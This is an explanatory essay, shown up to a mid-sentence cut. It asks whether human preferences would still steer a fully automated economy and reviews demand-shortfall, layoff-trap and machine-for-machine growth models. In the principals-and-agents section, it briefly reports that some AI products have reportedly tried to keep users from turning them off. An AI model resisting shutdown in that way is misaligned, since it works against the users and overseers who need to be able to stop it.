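# Who decides what robots produce, and whether human preferences still steer an economy run by AI

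## The objection and the terms it depends on

Full automation is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines can do every task in production and management, including making more machines. Economists use it mainly as a limiting case. Kenta Ikeuchi, in *Economics in the Age of AI*, presents it as a thought experiment and says it is not a forecast for the near future. The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, analyses the same state under the name "total automation".

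A common objection to forecasts of full automation is that an economy exists for people, so it cannot leave them behind. The objection takes two forms, which rest on different premises, so either can fail without the other. The sales claim is that firms need customers and customers need wages, so automation that leaves people without wages defeats itself. The purpose claim is that robots want nothing, so whatever they make must serve some human's wants.

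### The sales claim

The sales claim is old. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an essay of July 2025, traces it to the union leader Walter Reuther's quip to Henry Ford that robots do not buy cars. More recently, the former US labor secretary Robert Reich (2026) writes in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* that "AI corporations are of little value without enough demand". Reich expects AI to destroy millions of jobs. He also rejects the hope that people will just work shorter weeks, because he expects employers to pay three days' wages for a three-day week. Profits then go to an ever-smaller circle of owners, and everyone else has less money to buy what the machines produce.

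Reich sees this as a warning and a reason to redistribute. He lists wealth taxes, a public fund that owns half of all AI shares, and a basic income financed from corporate profits, and he hopes AI executives will change their minds once they realise how much they need consumers. Pant and Huria (2026), in *If AI Steals Our Jobs, Who’ll Be Left to Buy Stuff?*, present the same premise as good news for workers who fear for their jobs, arguing that only labour consumes.

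The reassuring version needs an extra step, from "firms would lose customers" to "so firms will not let it happen". That step is explicit in an older critique that the Lowy Institute reproduced in a post on robots and employment. According to the critique, humans differ from horses because humans are also useful as consumers. A person who values a product at more than it costs to supply is a business opportunity, and firms in a capitalist economy usually pursue such opportunities.

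The argument is weak as it stands. A person with no income may value a meal very highly and still have nothing to give for it, so no firm profits by supplying it. Sellers respond to purchasing power, the income and wealth people can spend on what they want. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2026) points out that anyone with a stock of food can find lions willing to eat it, but the lions give little in exchange. A firm that funded its own customers would be in much the same position, handing over money to get some of it back.

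Reich's version is more careful, but it also has a gap. Reich says that the money goes to owners, but not what they do with it. Somebody still makes a sale if owners spend it on yachts or more data centres, but sales fall if they do neither. So the claim about sales depends on how owners behave, and a shortfall in demand is possible but not inevitable.

### The purpose claim

Mises Wire's *No, Robots Cannot Replace Us* states the purpose claim in four words: "Robots do not value." The article comes from the Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics. On the Austrian view, economics is about using scarce means to satisfy wants, and a thing has economic value only through the wants it helps to satisfy. In the article's example, striking oil ruined a farmer before the combustion engine but made the same farmer rich afterwards, because people had found a use for oil. On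 this view, machines that produce everything would still be producing means, and the ends would have to come from people.

Mises Wire also asserts that no automated process can work out what people will want, so human entrepreneurs must always do the guessing. The purpose claim does not depend on this assertion. A machine that wants nothing itself might still predict a shopper's choices very well, which would put the entrepreneurs out of work but leave the purpose claim standing. Whether machines can make such predictions is an empirical question that the theory of value does not settle.

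Sami Mahroum made a similar case in Project Syndicate in May 2020. He observed that during the pandemic lockdowns, governments gave people money rather than rushing to automate the closed factories, because human desire and need ultimately drive supply and demand. That is a fair description of 2020, when the people receiving the money were also the workers whom governments expected to return.

In *The AI economy still depends on human nature*, the economist Daniel Sutter writes, "If AI serves us, human values will still shape our market economy." This claim depends almost entirely on whether AI does serve us and on who counts as "us". It could be true whether AI serves eight billion people or a few hundred.

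### What counts as consumption

Both claims lean on the word "consumption", which has a narrower meaning in economics than in ordinary speech. Anton Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* gives the textbook picture. An economy combines capital K (machines, buildings and other assets) with labour L, at some level of technology A, to produce output Y. People then divide the output:

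Y = A · F(K, L) = C + I + G

Here F is the production function, the rule that turns inputs into output. C is consumption, goods and services people use for their own ends. I is investment, spending on things that produce later output, such as factories, chips and robots. G is government spending. (A single country's equation would also include exports minus imports, which cancel out for the world as a whole.) Only C is supposed to provide utility, written u(C), which means roughly how well off people are.

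The equation excludes intermediate goods, which one producer sells to another and the buyer uses up in production. A baker's oven is investment, the flour is an intermediate good, and the loaf that a family eats is consumption. Statisticians leave the flour out of the total because the price of the loaf already includes its cost. The classification depends on the buyer and the use, so a kilowatt-hour of electricity is consumption in a family's kitchen but an intermediate good in a data centre.

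*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that the accounts currently record whatever an AI system uses up as business investment or intermediate goods, because they have no category for consumption by machines. Someone who says that all production is ultimately for human consumption may therefore be repeating an accounting convention rather than reporting a finding about the economy. Firms can also be customers, so "firms need customers" implies "firms need human customers" only if chains of sales between firms must end at a household. Whether they must is a question for models of growth.

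### Who gets the income

Economists also divide national income into the labour share, which is paid for work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in June 2026, put the labour share at about 60% over the long run. Korinek, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, put it at roughly two-thirds, with one-third going to capital. Since robots and AI systems count as capital, Korinek expects the capital share to grow as they take over work.

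That is likely, though automation alone does not guarantee it. In Patel's interview, Trammell noted that the labour share could hold up if people quickly had enough of every automated good and spent most of their money on the few things they still wanted a human to do. Trammell does not expect this, because new kinds of automated goods keep appearing, as they have since the days when a Mongolian herder could choose among horses, yogurt and yurts.

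The labour and capital shares don't measure how many people receive each kind of income, and someone with a job and a pension fund receives some of both. The number of recipients matters a great deal to the objection. Most adults can sell their labour, so wages give most of them some purchasing power, while capital income goes only to people who own capital.

### Consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers' choices decide what an economy produces. The term can be traced fairly precisely to William Harold Hutt, an economist trained at the London School of Economics, who used it in a manuscript he circulated privately in 1931 and built a chapter around it in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt meant that consumers are sovereign when they have not handed over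 to the state, for authoritarian use, their social power "to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". The *Economic Journal*'s reviewer admitted to not understanding the term.

Later economists often treated consumer sovereignty as an assumption about efficiency or welfare, but Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt paid only passing attention to efficiency and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. Hutt defended giving that power to consumers chiefly because it would promote political and social stability. His original concept therefore fits debates about automation better than the textbook version does.

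Hutt drew on an existing analogy between buying and voting. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that the market is a democracy in which "every penny gives a right of vote", and Ludwig von Mises used the same analogy in 1922. The obvious problem is that some people have many more pennies than others. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Hutt answered that the community ultimately controlled production and consisted mainly of poor people. His democratic case for markets therefore works only while poor people together have a good deal of money to spend. In the 1930s they had it because they earned wages, which full automation would eliminate.

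The economist Murray Rothbard found a different weakness in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. Hutt had said that a producer who wants something for its own sake is, to that extent, consuming. Rothbard replied that on this definition consumption always rules production, so the concept no longer distinguishes one economy from another. He wrote, "But the critical question is: which 'consumer'?" Rothbard was defending the right of producers to withhold their property from the market, not writing about robots, but his criticism applies to them too. An owner whose machines build a private palace and sell nothing to anyone is a consumer in Hutt's formal sense. The purpose claim would still hold in that world, but it gives everyone else no assurance that production will serve them.

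### Principals and agents

An AI system that wants nothing for itself may still not do as it is told. When someone acts on behalf of another person or body, economists call the one who acts the agent and the other the principal. Managers, for example, are the agents of shareholders. Problems arise because the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and because what the principal can measure and reward is seldom exactly what the principal wants. An AI agent, as the term is used here, is an AI system that plans and takes actions such as buying, selling or managing with little step-by-step direction.

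Sutter gives two examples of how the relationship can go wrong. Developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs, and the scores reflect someone's values, which may not be the user's. Some AI products have also reportedly tried to keep users from turning them off, which no customer wants. Both problems can arise even if the machine has no desires of its own. It can also be unclear who the principal is. Sutter notes that critics have long described people who use Facebook or Google for free as the product and advertisers as the customers.

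### Three questions and four channels

With these terms in hand, one can pull apart three questions that people on both sides often answer as if they were one:

- Can production continue without mass consumers?
- Whose preferences direct it?
- Through which channel do those preferences take effect?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if production can carry on well with few human buyers, it might still follow the wishes of a small group of owners, or of a government that most people elected. McAllester, for example, takes the economy's objective to be maximum production weighted by human market prices. This largely assumes that the preferences that count are those of the people who pay the prices, and it leaves open whether an automated system would keep pursuing that objective as the economy changed.

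The channels are purchases, ownership and investment, government, and instructions to machines.

For Hutt, people's preferences steer production through what they buy. Ikeuchi has this channel in mind when he describes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the purchasing power people would use to express their preferences once wages had gone.

An owner, by contrast, can direct resources without consuming anything. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, who could have the company pay out its profits and spend the money on himself but would rather see it build more data centres. Here control rights, the power to decide how an asset is used, matter more than income. A saver with a few shares in a fund that holds Meta stock gets some of the profits but has no say over the data centres.

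Government can tax, spend, regulate and own. A democratic government is the only channel that counts people equally, however much money they have. Depending on government also carries a risk, which Imas raised with Patel. If people can no longer live by their work and rely on a government cheque, it matters enormously who is in power. Imas thought that giving people shares of capital would be safer, since shareholders have property rights, though someone would have to choose which shares.

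Instructions to machines are the newest channel. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes parents who set the criteria that a robot nanny optimises, including how far the child should bond with the nanny rather than with them. Whoever writes such criteria for a factory or a bank has a great deal of power that is not exercised through purchases. Ikeuchi warns that even if everyone received an income, a gap could remain between those who control AI systems and those who merely have access to them.

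### A hundred people

A made-up economy shows why the question of whose preferences count needs separate treatment. A hundred people have a total income of 1,000. Wages make up 600 of this and are split equally, so each person earns 6 in wages. The other 400 is capital income and goes to ten of them, 40 each. Everyone spends all their income on consumption or investment, and there is no government.

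The ninety people without capital have 90 × 6 = 540 to spend, which is 54% of the total. The ten owners have 60 in wages and 400 in capital income, or 46%. Under full automation, total income doubles to 2,000, wages disappear, and the ten owners receive everything.

| | Before | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Income of each owner | 46 | 200 |
| Income of each non-owner | 6 | 0 |
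| Share of spending directed by humans | 100% | 100% |
| Share directed by the ninety non-owners | 54% | 0% |

Humans direct all spending in both columns, but in the second the ninety direct none of it. The numbers are invented and are not a forecast, but they show that human preferences can steer the economy even when most people's preferences do not.

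## Models of what happens when customers lose their wages

The sales claim is strongest as an argument about total spending. In *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013), the writer Martin Ford disagreed with the economist Paul Krugman, who had described a society that grows ever richer while the gains go to whoever owns the robots. Ford thought such a society would run out of buyers. He argued that only people and governments create final demand, because only they buy things for their own sake, and household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Firms can sell to each other, but the chain has to end at someone who wants the product. A robot that replaces a car worker "does not go out and consume", and if nobody can afford cars, the robot stops too. Jobs have so far returned purchasing power from producers to consumers, and Ford proposed a guaranteed income,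 funded partly by taxes on robot owners, to do the same once the jobs have gone.

Ford's argument skips some steps. The 70% figure is a share of spending, regardless of how many people do it, so a few very rich households could in principle replace many ordinary ones. Ford also counts everything a firm buys as an input, although a new factory is an investment. Ford could fairly reply that nobody builds a factory without expecting customers, but some factories make equipment for other factories. As with Reich's version, the outcome depends on what owners do with their money, which anyone building a model has to specify.

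### Fish and coconuts

The simplest model of a shortfall in demand is a parable that Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, credits to Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. The workers catch the fish and pick the coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and they spend all their wages. The owners are rich, but each eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

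Then someone invents nets that fish by themselves. The fishers lose their jobs but find work in the coconut groves. Total output rises, fish is cheaper, and the fishers, who still earn wages, may end up better off than before.

Next someone invents a coconut harvester that needs no workers. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want 10 of each item, or 200 items a day between them, while the machines could make 10,000. Nobody has a reason to run the machines at that rate, let alone build more, so output falls even though the island could produce more than ever.

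This fall in output depends on assuming that each owner wants only 20 items a day and that there is no investment or third good. If the owners had unlimited appetites, they would use whatever the machines made, and output would rise while the workers starved. Output would also hold up if the owners set the machines to building a harbour. The owners, who decide whether to automate, lose their customers but still eat exactly what they ate before, so automation isn't self-defeating for them.

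Imas also builds a version in which owners spend little of any extra income, rather than none of it. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Firms produce only what people buy, so output is

Y = B / (1 − m)

where B is baseline consumption, which households buy whatever their income, and m is the average share of an extra dollar that people spend. The division reflects the fact that one person's spending is another's income, part of which that person spends in turn. With a labour share of 60%, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If B is 38, output is 38 / 0.38 = 100.

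AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise B only to 40 because people already have nearly enough. Meanwhile, m drops to 0.235, so output falls by nearly 48%, to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

Imas argues that the labour share would have to collapse before output fell, but the essay's own figures suggest that a small drop could be enough. With B at 40, output falls once the labour share drops from 60% to below about 57%. The response to lower prices matters much more. If cheaper goods had raised B to 77, output would not have fallen even with a labour share of 5%.

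The formula also treats the money owners save as if it vanished, which Imas acknowledges. Normally, more saving pushes interest rates down until firms borrow and invest the money. If rates cannot fall far enough, output shrinks until people save no more than firms invest. In Imas's example, investment starts at 15% of output and would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. Without that rise, output falls to about 37. Imas calls such a rise unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable things to build, but they might well find them in an economy where it has just become possible to automate everything.

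### Falls in output that have other causes

Output can also fall when every product is sold. Casey Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy in which one firm is the only employer and the only seller of goods. The firm has a fixed stock of 50 units of capital and two ways of using it. The old technology also needs workers, who own no shares and refuse to work below a certain wage. The new technology needs only capital and produces A units of output per unit of capital.

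As AI improves, A rises from zero. Nothing changes until A passes 1, which is what one more unit of capital adds under the old technology. The firm then starts moving capital to the new technology, and by the time A reaches about 1.2 it employs nobody.

Barkan's parameters imply output of roughly 100 before the switch and a wage bill somewhat under half of that, which leaves the firm a little over 50 before it pays for its capital. After the switch, the firm produces about 60 and pays no wages. Output falls by about 40%, but profit rises because the firm saves more in wages than it loses in production. If A keeps rising, output recovers and passes its old level when A is around 2.

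In Barkan's model, the firm does better without its workers, who were also customers. This counts against the sales claim, even though output falls. The result also depends on a fixed stock of capital, which prevents the firm from using its higher profits to buy more machines. Barkan notes that output does not fall for some parameter values, and that earlier models with competition and growing capital predict unbounded growth. But even a temporary drop in output could do lasting harm if people starved, or if a financial crisis stopped AI from improving and left the economy stuck.

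Falling wages can also shrink an economy by reducing saving. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes "Robots Are Us", a model he built with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In the model, people work when young, save part of their wages and spend everything when old. Better software brings a boom for programmers at first. But software lasts, so new programmers have to compete with existing code, and wages fall. The young then save less, and the capital stock shrinks because it depends on their savings. In one simulation, Imas reports, national income rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

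In Kotlikoff's model, the young cannot save enough to maintain the capital stock. He presents this as a case of demand destroying supply, but it's nearly the reverse of what happens on the island, where the owners have more income than they can use.

Consumption can also fall when prices adjust freely and no machine stands idle. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026), household consumption and capital both fall if automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes existing equipment obsolete and enriches few households. Both rise if productivity grows faster, less equipment becomes obsolete and more households own the gains. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases. Bayraktar chose several key parameters rather than measuring them, so even the direction of the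 effect remains uncertain.

### The layoff trap

If automation did threaten everyone's sales, firms that saw the danger might be expected to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they might not. They consider an industry of N identical firms. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, and the industry loses ℓ in sales. But the worker was buying from all the firms, not just the former employer, so the firm that made the layoff bears only ℓ/N of the loss and keeps the whole of s. It therefore automates a share a of its tasks, where

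k · a = s − ℓ/N

and k measures how quickly further tasks get harder to automate. Firms that chose together to maximise their joint profit would count the whole loss and stop at k · a = s − ℓ.

The paper's illustrative numbers set the wage at 1 and the cost of AI at 0.3, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, the equations give these results:

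| | No automation | Best joint choice | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income (start = 100) | 100 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Change in profit per task, as a share of the wage | 0 | +6.1% | +1.6% |

A monopolist would choose a rate of 35% without any agreement, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. With very many firms, the rate approaches 70%, twice the best joint choice. The damage in this model comes from competition, whereas Barkan's model attributes it to a lack of competition.

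At 65% both workers and owners are worse off than at 35%, though owners still earn slightly more than if nobody had automated. Owners earn less than they would without any automation only if the lost sales are large compared with the savings. In the extreme case, every task is equally easy to automate and each layoff costs the industry more in sales than it saves in wages. The firms then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each automates completely because that is its own best move, although all of them would earn more if none did.

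That extreme case requires fairly expensive AI. If AI costs almost nothing, a layoff saves nearly the whole wage, and the lost sales cannot exceed the wage. Firms that could easily automate every task would then choose full automation even if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that AI which produces more per task can widen the gap between the competitive and joint choices, because each firm tries to take market share from the others. Even so, the trap seems more relevant to a transition than to an economy that has already automated everything.

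Production does not fall in the basic model either. Each task yields one unit of output whether a human or a machine does it, so the industry makes as much as before, but sells it more cheaply. Revenue and profits fall, and anyone who still has an income pays less.

Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. In the seven-firm example, the tax would be 30% of the wage. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes a firm's decision about how many workers to lay off. A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however many workers it lays off. Retraining and giving workers shares narrow the gap. A voluntary agreement among firms fails because each firm gains by breaking it.

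The model also estimates how much a firm would get back if it funded its own customers, as some hope firms will. A firm that gives its workers an extra dollar out of profits gets back only its share of what they spend in the industry, which is about seven cents when there are seven firms.

The model's biggest weakness is its treatment of owners, who at first spend nothing on the industry's product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later let owners spend half their profits in the industry, the automation rate in the example falls only from 65% to about 61%. But the model has only one industry, so anything owners spend elsewhere counts as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. It could also overstate the problem, because when owners spend their profits on a data centre, that money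 becomes another business's revenue. They present the trap as a vulnerability and do not claim that a crisis is under way.

### What owners do with the money

In February 2026 James Van Geelen, the founder of Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah published a widely read essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which imagined a similar shortfall across the whole economy. As Brady (2026) summarises it in Fortune, white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing power grow far richer. The result is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

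In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. In the essay's scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%. The ten points that labour loses go to owners, who spend some of the money and save the rest, which finances investment. Albrecht points out that firms in the essay also spend hundreds of billions on data centres, which is a large source of demand.

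That rules out Ghost GDP but not a slump, because output equals income at every level of output, including in a depression. On Imas's island, the 200 items the machines make are also 200 items of income for the owners. Albrecht relies on falling prices to prevent a slump, since people buy more of the unsold goods as they get cheaper. But lower prices help only people who still have some income.

Imas and Trammell made the case against a collapse in demand more carefully in their June 2026 interview with Patel. Imas said the economy would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit where they wanted nothing more, and if the money they left unspent also stayed out of investment. Getting less and less out of each additional purchase would not be enough. Trammell had told Imas that these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of the essay. Patel found it especially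 hard to imagine a world with human-level AI and no demand for more data centres and chip factories to run it.

Imas also contrasted the scenario with the Great Depression, when technology was not expanding what the economy could produce. I put less weight on that comparison, because the island's machines stood idle even though they could produce plenty. Investment is the more convincing reply, because owners have a reason to build new machines as long as the machines earn a good return, whoever buys the final product.

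Owners' spending may not be steady, however. In a briefing on AI and the economy, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute judged that high share prices had so far supported spending more than the construction of data centres had, and that both were fragile. A fall in share prices could cause an ordinary recession, which would not be evidence about the limits of automation.

### Whether owners can have enough

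People do get enough of particular goods. Imas notes that lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800. By the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. Food is similar, and farming has shrunk as a share of the economy as it has become more productive.

For total demand to stop growing, people would need to have enough of everything, including goods that nobody has invented yet. Trammell's Mongolian herder could not have predicted what later generations would spend their money on. Imas gives air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as examples, and suggests that AI might add life-extending treatments. Computing power is a current example. Patel noted that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although better chips had come out and the world had far more computing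 power. More capable AI models had made each chip more valuable. This runs counter to Trammell's joke that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, could equally mean that people keep running out of uses for it. The H100 is only one product during an investment boom, but in this case new uses raised demand faster than supply grew, even though supply grew very rapidly.

Trammell argued that owners who never feel they have enough will save more than the rest and, in the long run, hold most of the wealth. If so, total demand could keep growing even if most owners were satisfied, because the richest owners would still want to explore the universe. Owners who had enough manufactured goods might also pay for human services.

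A hard limit on wants therefore seems least likely among owners, whose spending would matter most. But their new wants would not necessarily give anyone else an income. Under full automation, an owner who develops a taste for space travel would buy rockets built by machines, and nobody would earn wages for building them.

### Governments as a source of customers

Governments can supply the missing income directly. Imas favours a public fund that owns capital and pays dividends to every citizen, much as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. People could not sell their stakes, because someone with no wages who lost a stake to a scam or an emergency would have nothing left. In the interview Imas also discussed a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. It could take effect as soon as it became law, whereas shares take time to pay off. Trammell pointed out that the tax and the benefit need not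 take the same form. A government could, for example, tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone.

Imas expects political pressure to force some such change well before GDP starts to shrink. In the interview he cited Andy Hall's observation that a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points completely changes the political mood, and he noted how quickly governments acted during the pandemic. He thinks gradual job loss could be among the worst outcomes, because it may never create an emergency that governments feel the same urgency to address. American telephone operators lost their jobs gradually between 1920 and 1940, and many moved into work that paid less.

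### A recession or a permanent limit

Policy may determine whether a slump happens. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to capitalists, who save much of theirs. If the central bank does nothing, consumption falls. Firms expect weak sales and invest less, so output drops and unemployment rises, even though productivity has improved.

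If the central bank instead acts to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, led at first by investment. Later, workers consume more than they did before automation because they receive a smaller share of a much larger output.

The central bank faces two difficulties. Early on, real wages have to fall if firms are to keep employing everyone. Wages in money terms adjust slowly, so the fall has to come through inflation. Later, workers' spending may be so weak that full employment requires an interest rate below zero, which the central bank cannot set in the model. Employment subsidies help with both problems because they lower the cost of hiring workers and support workers' incomes. Fornaro and Wolf think monetary policy alone may not be enough to prevent a slump, though they do not predict one.

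This would be an ordinary recession, with idle workers and machines that a government could put back to use by subsidising employment. But in the model, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that firms have not automated, so it approaches zero as automation becomes complete. With no employment left to subsidise, people without capital would need transfers or a share of ownership, even if the central bank did its job well.

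According to the trading firm Citadel Securities, a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, very little investment and no constraint on computing power (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI*, 2026). Citadel also argued that firms will keep human workers wherever computing costs more than they do (Fortune, 2026). These are good reasons to doubt that a slump is close. They are less reassuring about full automation, where labour has already been replaced and investment and government action would have to prevent the shortfall in demand.

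A permanent limit would require both to fail indefinitely and owners to stop wanting anything new. Imas doubts that all the necessary conditions would hold at once. The island example assumes that they do. Even there, the shortage of customers limits only how much the owners choose to produce, not automation, because machines already do all the work when output falls. Feeding all 100 workers as well as the owners feed themselves would take another 2,000 items a day, and the idle machines could make 9,800. A government could order the transfer, or the owners could choose to make it, but no owner would earn anything from it.

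## Models of machines producing for other machines

Martin Ford argued that every chain of sales between firms must end at a person or a government. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had denied this in the 1890s. He reasoned that when a machine replaces a worker, demand for food and clothing falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises to make up for it. Total demand could therefore grow while consumption shrank, as long as industries expanded in the right proportions to one another. He blamed gluts only on wrong proportions, not on workers' poverty.

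Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its limit by imagining an almost fully automated economy, in which machines replace every worker but one, who keeps the machines running. The capitalists consume as much of the output as they like. If they would rather accumulate, the economy uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out.

### The objections of Luxemburg and Bukharin

Tugan-Baranovsky based his proof on Karl Marx's arithmetic scheme of an economy, which has one department for means of production and another for consumer goods. He put in different numbers and produced a table in which nothing went unsold. Rosa Luxemburg replied in *The Accumulation of Capital* that this kind of accumulation can go on for as long as the ink and paper last. She was right that a table that adds up shows only that the purchases and sales are consistent, not that any capitalist would have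 a reason to make the investments in it. The same limit applies to the growth models that economists have built since.

Tugan-Baranovsky also pointed out that industries making producer goods were growing faster than industries making consumer goods. Luxemburg quotes Karl Kautsky's explanation that a peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now contribute to a single shirt, including makers of rails for the trains that carry the cotton. Most of these firms sell only to other firms, but all their work still helps produce a shirt. A rising share of sales between businesses is therefore poor evidence that production no longer serves consumers.

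In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin disagreed with both Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranovsky. He accused Luxemburg of treating accumulation as impossible in a purely capitalist economy, when Marx had said only that it leads to crises. Against Tugan-Baranovsky, he argued that coal and iron have two possible uses. If they go into machines, railways and textile mills, the economy will eventually produce far more cloth, and if nobody can buy it, the mills and their suppliers will fail. If they are used only to produce more coal and iron, production serves no purpose and the last worker might as well do nothing.

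The argument about cloth holds for machinery that can do only one job, since a loom cannot mine coal. It is weaker for general-purpose robots, which could stop weaving and build more robots when cloth stopped selling. Bukharin also assumed that extra coal needs extra miners, who would buy some of the cloth, but under full automation there would be no miners to buy it.

The spitting worker is an objection to the purpose of the process and doesn't show that the process would stop. Someone who controls the mines and wants more coal and iron can keep producing them. Bukharin's other argument was about prices. Tugan-Baranovsky accepted the Austrian theory that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they help to make. On that theory, coal and iron that never help to make boots or bread should be worth nothing, and it is hard to see how firms could trade them.

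### Ten robots

John von Neumann's growth model, published in English in 1945, is an answer to the argument about prices. Von Neumann, a mathematician, asked how fast an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production.

Suppose ten robots spend a year building more robots and, after allowing for wear, leave twelve. If nobody takes any away, the stock grows by 20% a year. After t years it is

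10 × 1.2^t

or about 62 after ten years, a 6.2-fold increase. (A fraction of a robot is a half-built one.) Now suppose the owners take half of each year's surplus for themselves, as household servants, say. The productive stock then grows by 10% a year and reaches about 26, a 2.6-fold increase. The owners get one servant in the first year and 2.4 in the tenth, so consumption grows too.

Von Neumann's own model has many goods and many ways of making them, and its solution is the mix that lets all the goods grow together as fast as possible. Adding just steel to the example shows where prices come from. Eight of the ten robots make 3 tonnes of steel a year each. The other two are builders, and each turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new robot a year. Nothing wears out. The economy begins the year with 20 tonnes of steel, which the builders use up, and ends it with twelve robots and 24 tonnes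 of steel. Both robots and steel have grown by 20%, and if the robots divide up as before, next year's 2.4 builders will need exactly 24 tonnes.

Nobody consumes anything in this economy, but steel still has a definite price of one-fifteenth of a robot per tonne. At that price, a steelmaking robot earns 3/15, or a fifth, of its own value in a year. A robot that builds other robots starts with itself and steel worth two-thirds of a robot, and ends with two robots, which is also a gain of a fifth. At any other price, one job would pay better than the other, and owners would move their robots to it. Steel is valuable here because it helps to make more robots, so coal and iron could also have prices in an economy that made no boots or other consumer goods.

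The example's interest rate is 20%, the same as its growth rate. Itaki's *The dual equation and the net economic resource* treats this match between prices and quantities as von Neumann's main conclusion. The match depends on owners reinvesting everything. If they consume half the surplus, the return on a robot is still 20%, but growth is only 10%. Michio Morishima extended the model in 1960 to include capitalists who consume part of their profits, as the History of Economic Thought Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains.

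Von Neumann's model describes an economy with human workers, not robots. The workers consume only what they need to live, and he counted this consumption as a cost of production. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares these workers to draft animals. Replacing the workers with machines changes the inputs, for example from bread to electricity, but not the mathematics.

The model also assumes unlimited natural resources, which matters more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens without that assumption. If production needs land and nobody can make more of it, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains, and growth cannot continue without better technology. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to factors nobody can accumulate. Today those factors include labour and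 receive about two-thirds of income, so technical progress of 1% a year gives growth of about 1.5%. Under full automation, only land would be left, and if it received 5% of income, the same progress would give growth of 20%.

That result assumes land's share stays at 5%. If machines could not do without land, its share would rise towards 100% and growth would stop. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is close, partly because the Earth receives more than 5,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use.

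### Humans and machines on equal terms

Von Neumann's model shows that production can feed on itself, but it still treats machines as things that people use. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops that distinction. Economists usually say that humans consume and supply labour, while machines receive investment and supply capital services. In Korinek's framework, both humans and machines "absorb" resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply inputs to production. The market clears when

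X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

Here X^h is everything humans absorb and X^m is everything machines absorb. The production function F gives output Y from human labour L^h and machine labour L^m, each multiplied by its productivity A, and from T, a factor such as land or energy that nobody can reproduce.

The equation can balance with X^h and L^h both at zero, provided the machines produce enough for their own upkeep. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". The machines need not be conscious, because they only have to absorb resources and supply inputs.

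This answers Ford well, since machines can replace the final buyer, but it answers the purpose claim less well. A server uses electricity whether it is running a hospital for patients or copying itself for no one's benefit, and the equation does not distinguish between the two.

The framework says more about competition for land. In a companion talk, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, asks when machines allow an economy to support more people. Let s^h and s^m be the output needed to keep one human and one machine going, and let α be land's share in production. If

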